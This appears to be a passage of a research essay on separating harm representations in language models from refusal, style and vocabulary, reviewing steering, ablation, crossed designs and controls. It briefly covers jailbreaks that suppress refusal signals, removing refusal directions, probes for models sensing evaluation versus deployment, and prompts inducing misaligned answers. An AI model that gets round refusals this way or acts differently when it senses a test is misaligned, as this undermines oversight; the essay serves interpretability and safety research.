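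A more informative test limits the classifier to features that should have little to do with harm, such as length, final punctuation, average word rarity and the frequencies of function words. If the classifier still separates the two sides well, the matching has probably left a difference in style. Choosing the features takes some judgement, because even function words can determine harm. In the two questions about signing a cheque, the harm depends entirely on whether the prompt has "my" or "her".

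## Can steering tell harm apart from refusal and style?

Researchers can match harmful and harmless prompts on length, politeness and punctuation, but not on refusal, because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Even in a perfect minimal pair, the model will usually refuse the harmful prompt and answer the harmless one. If its activations already reflect which reply is coming, the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts includes refusal as well as harm.

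Harm makes the model prepare a refusal, and that preparation changes the activation. Refusal is therefore a *mediator* of harm's effect, rather than an ordinary confounder that is a separate property of the text. The difference in means still correctly estimates the total effect of harm, but researchers looking for a representation of harm want only the part that doesn't pass through refusal. Steering might separate harm from refusal, because it shows how a direction affects the model's behaviour.

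The best-known refusal direction comes from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences in mean activations between harmful instructions from public lists and harmless ones from Alpaca, then kept the vector that best controlled refusal. Removing this vector made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the vector added, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

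That reply has two possible explanations. Steering may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, which led it to refuse. Or steering may have triggered the refusal directly, and the model then gave the kind of reason refusals usually contain. The original prompts can't show which is right, because harm and refusal vary together in them.

### Reading two tokens instead of one

Chat models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mistakes to separate harm from refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which is part of the formatting that follows the instruction. The models refused much less often without that formatting, which suggested that the refusal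 forms there.

The researchers located two clusters of activations, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it answered. Then they checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to.

| Group | Closer cluster if activations reflect harm | Closer cluster if activations reflect refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
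| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The mistakes matched the harm column at the last token of the instruction and the refusal column at the last token of the prompt. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but both groups fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model only at the last token of the instruction.

The summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* includes a counterargument about the last token of the prompt, which is that the model may misclassify some requests. If it classifies a question about killing a Python process as violent, that error could put the question's activation in the harmful cluster and lead to the refusal. The clusters would then still reflect harm, but as the model classifies it.

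Wording could also explain part of the result at the last token of the instruction. Harmful prompts that the model answers probably share vocabulary with harmful prompts it refuses, so the two groups would have similar activations even if the activations reflected only vocabulary. The refused harmless prompts are better evidence that the activations reflect more than vocabulary, because they were closer to the harmless cluster even though prompts that trigger a mistaken refusal often contain alarming words.

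Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference in means at each position. They call the difference at the instruction's last token the harmfulness direction and the difference at the prompt's last token the refusal direction. They report that in Llama 2 the two directions have a cosine of only about 0.1, an angle of about 84°.

Choosing a different token doesn't make the prompts better matched. *HARC* (2026) extracts both directions from the same 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Any difference between these sources, such as vocabulary or final punctuation, can affect both directions.

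### When "No" means harmless

Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the model should answer with a word of agreement when a request is harmful. They told the model what the user wanted, asked whether the request could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The table shows their examples.

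| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Something dangerous | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction seems to change how the models assess a request, since its effect is hard to explain as promoting particular words. If it only promoted words of refusal, the answer about the cake would have stayed "No", and if it only promoted words like "Certainly", it wouldn't have made the models refuse ordinary requests.

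The refusal direction is harder to interpret. One reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, since a model that refuses declines to answer. The reader argued that if steering only produced "No", this could count against the name "refusal direction". The researchers replied that the direction is named for its effect, which is to promote words that express refusal, and that this may be shallower than a decision to decline. They expected mixed results without the instruction to choose between two words, because the model might decline to answer or might still say something like "No".

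The objection also limits what the cake example can show. If the refusal direction makes "No" more likely, the answer would stay "No" even if steering somewhat raised the model's assessment of how harmful cakes are. The dangerous request is more informative because adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what a harm direction should do. So the push towards "No" outweighs any effect on the model's assessment of harm, though there could still be one.

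*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) steered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as it classified requests as safe or unsafe, a task in which a refusal looks different from a verdict. Subtracting a direction for compliance made the model refuse ("I cannot assist"), while subtracting a direction for perceived harmfulness made it classify the request as safe. This supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal. But the researchers extracted the harmfulness direction using instructions such as to always perceive the request as harmful and classify it as unsafe, so the direction could partly represent being told to give a particular verdict.

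Neither test separates harm from alarming subject matter. Steering with a direction for violent vocabulary could also lead a model to say that a cake might cause harm, because violent words are a good reason to expect harm. The tests do make it unlikely that the harmfulness direction is only a refusal direction.

The separation can help detect harmful prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. They built a detector called Latent Guard from the harmfulness signal. They report that on harmful prompts that try to persuade the model, Latent Guard was 75% accurate on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. Llama Guard 3 did better on the plainer prompts that Llorente-Saguer used. With cut-offs that gave false alarms on 1% of harmless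 prompts, it caught 93% of the harmful ones, and Latent Guard caught 58%.

### Models that no longer refuse

Another way to separate harm from refusal is to look for a harm direction in models that rarely refuse. Llorente-Saguer compared three versions of models from four families: the base model before instruction tuning, the chat model, and a community-made version of the chat model with its refusal direction removed. Most had between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. The AUROC for detecting harmful prompts differed by at most 0.003 between the chat models and the modified versions. With the best method, the largest gap between any two versions in the same family was 0.013.

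The detector therefore works even when the model doesn't refuse. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged. But a direction based on wording would also survive the loss of refusal, and Llorente-Saguer's directions could reflect wording because they come from unmatched datasets. Vocabulary is probably not the whole explanation, since the directions also worked on the safe but alarming prompts from XSTest.

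Llorente-Saguer also found that the harm direction depends strongly on how researchers read the activations. One method used the activation at the last token of the formatted prompt, as Arditi and colleagues did. The other took the largest value in each activation dimension across all tokens. In four small chat models, the two methods produced directions about 73° apart at the same layer. Both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, and each had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 when applied to the other method's activations.

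An angle of 73° corresponds to a cosine of 0.29. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the two harm directions probably have something in common, but they are far from interchangeable. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction and fitted a new one, AUROC changed by at most 0.02 for detection with the maximum-value method but fell by 0.19–0.40 for detection at the last token.

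The experiment can't establish that one of these directions represents harm and the other refusal. The maximum-value method combines numbers from different tokens into a vector that may not match the activation of any single token, and some of the 73° could come from this operation. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to the extraction method, and that these measurements can't show whether the directions reflect one underlying feature or two.

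Training can also rotate the harm direction. In Gemma 3, the base model's harm direction was 73° from the chat model's. Using the base direction on the chat model lowered the AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.92. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 75% to 18%. In the other three families, the angle was 17–39° and the AUROC changed by at most 0.01.

### Different kinds of refusal

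Models refuse for reasons other than harm. They may lack an ability, or the request may be too vague to answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The refused requests include hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and questions that assume the model has a body.

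In Gemma 2, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4–0.6 with one another, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals over missing abilities or information. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions are fairly consistent across categories of harm, which is compatible with these results because they studied only safety refusals.

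The directions had similar effects on how often the model refused. Joad and colleagues tested them on 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. They chose the prompts so that Gemma, without steering, refused 50% of each half. Adding any one of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% in both halves. The direction from incomplete questions, which has little to do with harm, raised it to 92% and 94%. The same direction had a weaker effect in Llama, where the rates were 65% and 70%, and almost no effect in Qwen.

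Studies that validate a harm direction by showing that it causes refusals have a serious problem, because in Gemma a direction for incomplete questions would pass the same test.

The wording of the refusals showed differences between the directions that the refusal rate did not. Steering with directions from questions about the model's body led to replies stressing that the model isn't human. Directions from incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion, and several of the safety directions led to warnings about danger or illegality.

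However, these differences could come from the subject of the requests rather than from refusal itself. Each kind of refusal goes with its own kind of request, and most of the directions were computed with the same pool of harmless prompts. A direction could combine refusal with the subject of the requests, so the subject could affect the wording of the reply.

Joad and colleagues looked for features shared across kinds of refusal using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few active features from a large set. They found a small set of features that recurred across the kinds of refusal and a larger number specific to one or a few kinds. Steering with combinations of ten refusal features also raised refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts. Random combinations had much weaker effects, so a large push in an arbitrary direction is not enough to explain the increase.

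### What a successful steering test proves

Suppose that a harm direction passes a stricter test, and the model changes its assessment of a request exactly as expected. Other directions could still have produced the same result. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, describe the problem with a linear approximation. If $o(h)$ is the list of scores a model gives to possible next tokens when the activation is $h$, then adding a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ gives

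$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

The matrix $J$ describes how small changes in the activation affect the scores. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

Steering with $v + v_0$ therefore gives the same output as steering with $v$, and no test of the output can tell them apart.

In the earlier example with commands, suppose the second number in an activation has no effect on how the rest of the model produces a reply. Steering with the tilted direction $(2, 1.8)$ then changes the reply exactly as steering with the true harm effect $(2, 0)$ does, although the tilted direction is a much worse detector of harm. A direction badly confounded by poor matching could therefore pass a steering test.

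The exact version of this argument holds only if real models have such vectors. A model's vocabulary usually has many more entries than an activation has numbers, so there may be no change to the activation that leaves every score the same. $J$ also varies with the prompt, so $v_0$ would have to leave the scores unchanged for every prompt. A weaker version is more plausible, in which many directions have little effect on the particular behaviour that researchers measure.

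Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support the weaker version. They steered two models on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which they treat as negligible. They also compared steering vectors computed from mean differences with ones computed from principal components. The cosines between these vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the traits never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. This comparison is informative only if each vector has a large effect by itself, since two weak vectors would also have similar effects.

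The next-token scores changed much more. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved the scores 85–105% as far as the original steering had, and in Llama, 54–84% as far. So the outputs differed, even though the trait classifiers rated them similarly.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores more than adding the perpendicular vector, which caused only 47–73% as much change. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding the perpendicular one, so we would expect a ratio of about 71% even if all directions mattered equally. The ratios for Qwen, 67–73%, are close to that. The lower ratios for Llama are better evidence that some directions matter less.

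None of the five traits was harm, but a refusal count is at least as coarse as a trait score, so many different vectors could probably produce the same count. Measuring more of the output, including the style of the replies, would rule out some of those vectors.

### Changing the answer without changing the judgement

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a case where steering seemed to repair a model's reasoning but mostly changed which label it chose. They asked models whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. For example, if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice, but nobody can be married to herself. Llama 3.2 1B answered "entailment" to nearly every question, so it got almost all the entailments right and all the contradictions wrong.

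The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between the model's successes and failures, but the correct answer was "entailment" for the successes and "contradiction" for the failures. The vector could therefore represent either better reasoning or a preference for one label, which Yuan and Vlachos call the *label-outcome confound*. When they applied the vector only to the questions the model had been getting wrong, the model's accuracy rose to 100%.

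To find out what had changed, they applied the same vector to questions the model already answered correctly, a test they call *cross-rule transfer*. These answers should have stayed correct if the vector had repaired the reasoning, but accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of 500 questions. Tests on unrelated tasks, such as trivia, would have missed this because "contradiction" isn't one of their possible answers.

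Two further experiments support the same conclusion. On three other reasoning tasks, simply raising the target label's score gave the same accuracy as steering. Steering only at the final label corrected the target answers, while steering only during the written reasoning corrected none of them.

The paper's results for different steering strengths don't quite fit its conclusion. According to the text, no strength corrected the contradictions without damaging the other answers. But the table gives 100% accuracy on the full test set for three weaker strengths, even when the researchers steered every question. If the table is right, the damage may come from steering too strongly.

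Harm datasets can have the same confound. If a model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, a vector that separates the two kinds of prompt also separates refusals from answers. Yuan and Vlachos warn that a safety intervention might only promote refusal words while leaving harmful capabilities intact. The question about the cake is a useful check because calling something harmful and refusing to answer require different words in that case.

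### A direction that detects but does not steer

A direction can also track a condition accurately yet have no clear effect when researchers steer with it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* studies whether bad advice in a prompt leads a model to give bad answers to unrelated questions. In a Gemini model, reckless financial advice led to such answers 30 percentage points more often when the prompt presented it as example answers to continue than as documents to consult.

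The researchers then looked for a related direction in gpt-oss-20B, an open model. They combined harmful or safe text with either a neutral instruction or an instruction to follow the pattern in the text, and computed

$$(\text{harmful, follow} - \text{harmful, neutral}) - (\text{safe, follow} - \text{safe, neutral})$$

This removes the average effects of harmful text and of the instruction, leaving only the effect specific to their combination. The resulting direction is specific to harmful text presented as something to continue, rather than to harm in general.

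On new questions, the same contrast measured along this direction was 24.7, larger than along any of 100 random directions. The direction came from financial advice but also worked on advice about extreme sports. It was almost perpendicular to the direction for harmful content.

Steering gave a different picture. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers when the researchers subtracted each direction from its activations.

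| Direction subtracted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 20.3% |
| The combination direction, at three increasing strengths | 12.5%, 12.5%, 18.8% |
| Random directions | 6–22% |
| Harmful content | 6.2% |
| Style | 18.8% |

At its greatest strength, the combination direction did no better than the controls. Adding it reduced the share of misaligned answers to 9.4%, when it should have increased it. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the direction causes the behaviour.

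The test was too small to rule out a modest effect. The percentages are consistent with 64 answers per condition; if so, 20.3% and 12.5% would be 13 and 8 answers. It was also fairly easy for the direction to beat random ones on projection, because the researchers had fitted it to that same contrast.

The projections may help explain the failure. The paper attributes the pattern to harmful text with the instruction to follow it. But the average projection it reports for harmful text falls slightly, from 235.8 with the neutral instruction to 232.4 with the instruction to follow. If these averages come from the same test as the contrast of 24.7, the projection for safe text must fall by about 28. The direction might then mainly reflect how the instruction changes the processing of safe text, and there would be little reason to expect it to control misaligned answers.

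### Why removing a direction is a different test

Adding a direction shows whether it can produce a behaviour. Removing it shows whether the model depends on it when processing real prompts. The operations also treat activations differently:

$$\text{adding: } h + \alpha \hat r \qquad\qquad \text{removing: } h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

Adding a direction moves every activation by the same amount, and researchers can increase $\alpha$ until they see an effect. Removing a direction sets every activation's projection onto it to zero, so the size of the change varies between activations and researchers can't increase it.

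This difference can explain why many directions cause refusals when added but do little when removed. Suppose that the model's refusal signal lies along one direction, and that a researcher's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with it, as is typical for two of Joad and colleagues' directions. Adding the researcher's direction is half as effective as adding the true one, but doubling the strength makes up for this. Removing it leaves

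$$1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$$

of the original signal along the refusal direction. The model still has three-quarters of the signal, which may be enough for a refusal.

Joad and colleagues found roughly this pattern. In Gemma, removing the direction for any single kind of refusal turned at most 14% of the model's refusals of harmful prompts into other replies. Removing a direction pooled across all the kinds changed 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen, though in Qwen some individual directions also had large effects. They write that removing the safety direction suppressed most safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the 2–14% they report for that direction on the combined test set.

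Removing a direction could also show that it is contaminated by style. In the example with commands, the tilted direction has a cosine of 0.74 with harm. Removing it would leave about 45% of the harm signal and erase about 45% of the signal for commands. The model might then become worse at telling commands from questions, but researchers would have to measure this separately because a refusal rate wouldn't show it.

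A strong effect from removal still needs careful interpretation, because a projection of zero isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose harmful prompts have an average projection of 12 and harmless ones 8. Subtracting 4 would give the harmful prompts the same average projection as the harmless ones, but removal subtracts an average of 12 from the harmful prompts and 8 from the harmless ones. The resulting activations could be unlike any the model normally produces, and its behaviour might change for that reason.

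A weak effect is ambiguous too, because the model may have the same information elsewhere. After Llorente-Saguer removed the harm direction found at the last token, a newly fitted direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.78. If the model can use what remains, removing a direction it normally relies on may hardly change its behaviour.

Better matching can also make steering results harder to interpret. A small 2026 study found that topic-matched prompts gave a much shorter difference vector than unmatched ones, and steering with it had almost no effect on refusals. Topic may have accounted for most of the unmatched vector's length, or the matched prompts may have differed less in harm.

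## Which study designs could separate harm from its correlates?

Researchers who match existing prompts are limited to what a collection contains, and in most collections harm and style are correlated. Those who write their own prompts can break that correlation by deliberately varying style. They can also add checks that a direction for harm would pass and a direction for style would fail.

### Writing every item in every style

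In a *crossed design*, researchers write a harmful and a harmless version of each item, and write both versions in every style they want to rule out. With two styles, each item produces four prompts.

| | Command | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Tell me how to read my flatmate's messages on this phone. | How do I read my flatmate's messages on this phone? |
| Harmless | Tell me how to read my own messages on this phone. | How do I read my own messages on this phone? |

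Let $\mu_{HC}$ be the average activation for harmful commands, $\mu_{NC}$ for harmless commands, and $\mu_{HQ}$ and $\mu_{NQ}$ for the two kinds of question. The harm effect averaged over styles is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{HC} - \mu_{NC}) + (\mu_{HQ} - \mu_{NQ})\big]$$

Suppose that harm adds $\tau$, a command adds $\gamma$, and a harmful command adds a further $\iota$ that neither harm nor commands add alone. The two brackets are then $\tau + \iota$ and $\tau$, so

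$$d = \tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\iota$$

The style effect $\gamma$ cancels, however large it is relative to $\tau$, because it appears on both sides of the subtraction for commands. In the earlier example, this would remove the whole 42° tilt caused by an excess of commands.

The interaction $\iota$ does not cancel, so researchers should report the difference between the two brackets as well as their average. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* gives an example of a misleading average, although it measures behaviour and not activations. When the prompt contained reckless financial advice, the model gave no misaligned answers under a neutral instruction, but 66.4% of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed to imitate the advice. Safe advice produced no misaligned answers under either instruction. The average effect of harmful content is therefore about 33 percentage points, which is far from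 the effect under either instruction.

Few experiments cross harm itself with style. One forum post, which the forum's moderators rejected, crossed harmful and neutral content with commands and statements in 20 sets of four sentences. It is too small and informal to count as evidence about harm, but it illustrates the design and one way to get it wrong. Only the commands are requests to the model, so the harmful statements may not be harmful in the same sense as the harmful commands.

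A stronger experiment studied whether models represent the difference between being tested and being used. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, suspected that probes for this difference respond to the layout of test questions, such as multiple choice. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and user requests of matched length, and another on four groups of prompts, one for each combination of context (test or use) and format. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test, using activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model.

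| Prompts | Should count as a test? | Usual probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Yes | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Yes | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | No | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the format almost perfectly but had learned almost nothing about the context. Rewriting users' requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect, so the problem came from layout rather than tone.

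The crossed probe's success is less convincing. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to mark it as a test, so a probe that classifies every one correctly is probably detecting which dataset the line came from. Devbunova describes this group as an approximation. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing all four versions from the same item, as in the table about messages, instead of filling the cells from different collections.

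The rewriting also introduced an error that made the usual probe look better than it was. The language model that turned requests into benchmark questions sometimes filled in the answers. The probe flagged only 55–70% of the rewritten requests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, crossed truth with negation in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A truth direction derived from affirmative statements separated true from false affirmative statements with an AUROC of 0.981. On negated statements its AUROC was 0.079, meaning it usually ranked false statements above true ones. The average of the affirmative and negated truth directions had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

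The average works even though the two directions have a cosine of −0.415. If they are equally long, their average lies about 57° from each of them. Harm directions from commands and questions could differ in the same way, and a study couldn't detect this using a dataset with only one of the two styles.

The choice of extraction method also matters more with crossed data. Vicidomini took the direction of greatest spread among pair differences from both kinds of statement. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the *difference* between the two truth directions and only 0.157 with their average, because when the effects point in partly opposite directions, the pair differences spread out most along the line between them. The mean is therefore safer than a principal component for crossed prompts.

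The main drawback of crossing is the number of prompts it requires. With $k$ two-valued style attributes in addition to harm, each item needs $2^{k+1}$ versions, so crossing seven style attributes for 200 items would take 51,200 prompts. Researchers could instead give each item a random combination of styles and write both its harmful and harmless versions in that combination. This takes 400 prompts and still keeps style the same within each pair, but each item appears in only one combination, so interactions are harder to estimate.

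Crossing harm with another attribute also requires that the attribute can change without changing the harm. Register and length usually can, but warmth sometimes can't. For example, if a note tells Priya that nobody wants her at the party, making it warm turns it into a different act, so the harm changes too.

### Rewriting a prompt twice

A language model can produce all these versions quickly, but it tends to change more than it was told to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction for this. It estimates how much one attribute of a text, such as its length, changes a reward model's score.

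Reber and colleagues have GPT-4o rewrite each text to change the attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back, and they compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o also corrects typos, so an original full of typos gets a worse score than its rewrite whatever the attribute. Comparing two rewrites avoids this problem because both have had their typos corrected.

One film review in the data begins with a vowel, contains many typos, and scores −7.6. Its rewrite, which begins with a consonant, scores −5.6, and so does the rewrite of that rewrite. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives a sensible estimate of 0.

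They tested this on a larger scale by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. As the share of misspelled words grew, the simple comparison of group averages and the single-rewrite method both estimated an increasingly harmful effect of starting with a vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In another test, on 9,374 reviews, they made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive and measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. The simple comparison's estimate closely tracked the planted correlation. The single-rewrite estimate drifted but stayed near zero, and the double-rewrite estimate did not move.

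The correction also matters for real reward models. Simple comparisons gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did, so these models' well-known preference for long answers may be mostly an artefact of simple comparisons. Rewriting about 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

Nobody seems to have applied it to a harm direction, but the change is simple: replace the score with the activation. Let $R_0$ make a prompt harmless and $R_1$ make it harmful. For an original prompt $x$ that is harmful, the difference is

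$$\delta = h\big(R_1(R_0(x))\big) - h\big(R_0(x)\big)$$

and for one that is harmless it is

$$\delta = h\big(R_1(x)\big) - h\big(R_0(R_1(x))\big)$$

The direction is the average of $\delta$ over all the prompts. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates are correct on average under two main assumptions, both of which look doubtful for harm.

This design assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes are the same whichever way it changes the attribute. GPT-4o's typo fixes meet this condition because it makes them in both directions. Rewrites that change harmfulness probably don't. Developers train language models to avoid writing harmful requests, so a rewriter asked to make a prompt harmful might refuse, weaken the request, or make the person asking sound exaggeratedly evil. When it makes prompts harmless, it might add politeness. Rewriting more prompts would not remove any such difference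 from the harm direction found in the model's representations.

The proof also requires the unintended changes to add the same amount to the outcome whether or not the attribute is present. Removing typos, for example, would have to shift the activations of harmful and harmless prompts by the same vector. This is stricter than the requirement for a reward, which is a single number.

A second pass through the rewriter may also add polish, represented by a vector $q$, that the first pass did not. If the pairs start from harmful prompts, the harmful side has been rewritten twice, so the direction gains $+q$. If they start from harmless prompts, it gains $-q$. Using equal numbers of each would cancel this error, which is a good reason to start from both kinds.

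*RATE* checks whether its estimate changes when researchers introduce a correlation into the original texts. This check would detect typos that survive the rewriting, but not a rewriter that makes every harmful prompt ruder, because that bias doesn't depend on the originals. To detect it, researchers would have to measure rudeness in the final rewrites.

Adding and removing harm can also test a harm direction once it has been found. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks explanations of why a reward model preferred one reply to another by adding the supposed cause to the worse reply and removing it from the better one. With GPT-4o's explanations of one reward model, the score moved as expected in 46% of the additions and 44% of the removals, but only 36% of the explanations passed both tests. More than a fifth of the explanations that passed the addition test failed the removal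 test. Likewise, a prompt's projection onto a harm direction should rise when the prompt is edited to be harmful and fall when a harmful prompt is made harmless.

### Placebo pairs and other controls

The two prompts in a *placebo pair* differ in an attribute correlated with harm, but not in harm itself. For example, "How do I repair my bicycle?" and "Could you please tell me how to repair my bicycle?" differ in politeness, but both are harmless. If a harm direction separates pairs like this one, it includes politeness or something correlated with it.

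The size of the gap matters more than whether there is one. In the example about commands, one set of placebo pairs would show that phrasing moves the tilted direction's score more than harm does, which can't be seen from the high AUROC on held-out prompts. Placebo pairs written from harmful prompts are also useful, since style may have a different effect there.

Researchers can also use placebo pairs to correct the harm direction, for example by computing a politeness direction from the pairs and removing that component. This works well when the attribute and harm have separate effects, but badly for an attribute like warmth, which overlapped heavily with care versus harm in the stories of Scherbakov and colleagues. Removing warmth there would remove most of the harm direction, and researchers couldn't tell how much of the removed part was harm.

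Placebo pairs can themselves be imperfect. *VoirDire* (2026) uses similar rewrites to find the irrelevant features that sway language models acting as judges. It proves that the error in the estimated nuisance directions is at most proportional to the size of the rewriting errors divided by the strength of the nuisance signal. A few careless rewrites therefore have little effect on the estimate for a strong attribute, such as format, but could badly distort the estimate for a weak one.

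*Untrained models* can test whether vocabulary alone separates the prompts. In the OLMo snapshots, a randomly initialised network separated badly matched prompts almost as well as a trained one. If an untrained network does the same on a new set of pairs, the words alone are enough to produce the score. If it can't separate them, the trained model's direction may still not represent harm, because it could depend on sarcasm or formality, which a trained model may represent in ways that an untrained one can't.

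*Shuffled labels* show how high a score could be by luck. Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within pairs 200 times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the choice of the best layer. The average AUROC was 0.588 rather than 0.5, because choosing the best of many layers raises the score even when the labels are random. In 5% of the runs, the AUROC was above 0.664. The real labels gave 0.938, which no shuffled run reached. Shuffling the labels only after choosing the layer would have missed this inflation.

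However, shuffling the labels does not test for confounding, because it breaks the direction's link with politeness as well as its link with harm. A direction that represented only politeness would still easily outperform the shuffled runs.

*Control directions* are built from the same prompts with other labels. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that training a base model to imitate a reasoning model rotated its direction for unsafe prompts by 30–35°. But 38 control directions, built from labels unrelated to safety such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median, rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation alone doesn't show damage to the model's representation of safety. The direction for length rotated more than the safety direction in all four model families.

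The same comparison would help test other claims about harm directions. A topic or style direction might be just as stable across layers as a harm direction, or change a model's answers just as much, as the style direction did in the steering test on bad advice. Comparing against random directions is a weaker test, because most of them don't correspond to anything in the prompts.

Researchers can control for refusal by keeping the same prompts and changing the model, as in the earlier tests on models that no longer refuse. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses models whose refusals weakened after further training on harmless data. A probe from before that training still separated harmful from harmless requests just as well at the request itself, but it kept only 38% of its separation at the last token of the formatting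 after the request. This fits the earlier evidence that refusal forms at that later position. The harmful and harmless requests come from different sources, and the paper acknowledges that its probes may respond to length or style, so it also tests them on requests from other datasets.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the reverse

In ordinary data, most correlates of harm occur together with harm. A *reversed case* has one without the other. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, 25 for each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and some have a harmless target ("What's the best way to gut a fish?") or a harmless setting, such as a video game. It also contains 200 clearly unsafe questions, made by slightly editing the harmless ones.

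XSTest was written to find chatbots that refuse too much, but its structure also suits probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* grouped each harmless type of question with its unsafe counterparts, trained a probe on seven of the eight groups, and tested it on the remaining one, so the probe had not seen that type of alarming question before. The probe beat the best text classifier on every group in all four models.

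XSTest contains only half of the reversal, because both its safe and unsafe questions use alarming words. It lacks harmful requests in mild words, such as "How do I get Grandma to sign this without reading it?" If harm adds $a$ to a prompt's projection and alarming words add $b$, the comparisons come out as follows.

| Comparison | Difference in projection |
|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words − harmless, mild words | $a + b$ |
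| Harmful, alarming words − harmless, alarming words (XSTest) | $a$ |
| Harmful, mild words − harmless, alarming words | $a - b$ |

With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the direction passes both the ordinary comparison and the XSTest one, but it scores a question about gutting a fish higher than a plan to cheat Grandma. Only this last comparison shows that the direction responds more strongly to vocabulary than to harm.

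A failure on this demanding test has two possible explanations: the direction may depend on vocabulary, or the model may not have recognised the mild request as harmful. Vicidomini's work on truth shows that a direction's score can depend on what the model knows. The truth direction scored 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model knew, but 0.792 on pairs from a harder dataset, where the model could reproduce only 32% of a sample of facts. Researchers should therefore also ask the model whether each mild request could hurt someone, and separately analyse the requests it recognises as harmful.

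### Keeping the edited word away from the last token

When the edited word is also the last token, as in the text pairs of Zeng and colleagues, the difference between activations includes the difference between the two words. Vicidomini measured the effect of adding a full stop after the edited word, so that both sentences of a pair end in the same token. With the full stop, the two activations are identical at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined any tokens, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Without it, the AUROC at that layer averaged 0.534 across six models, although nothing there could represent whether a sentence is true.

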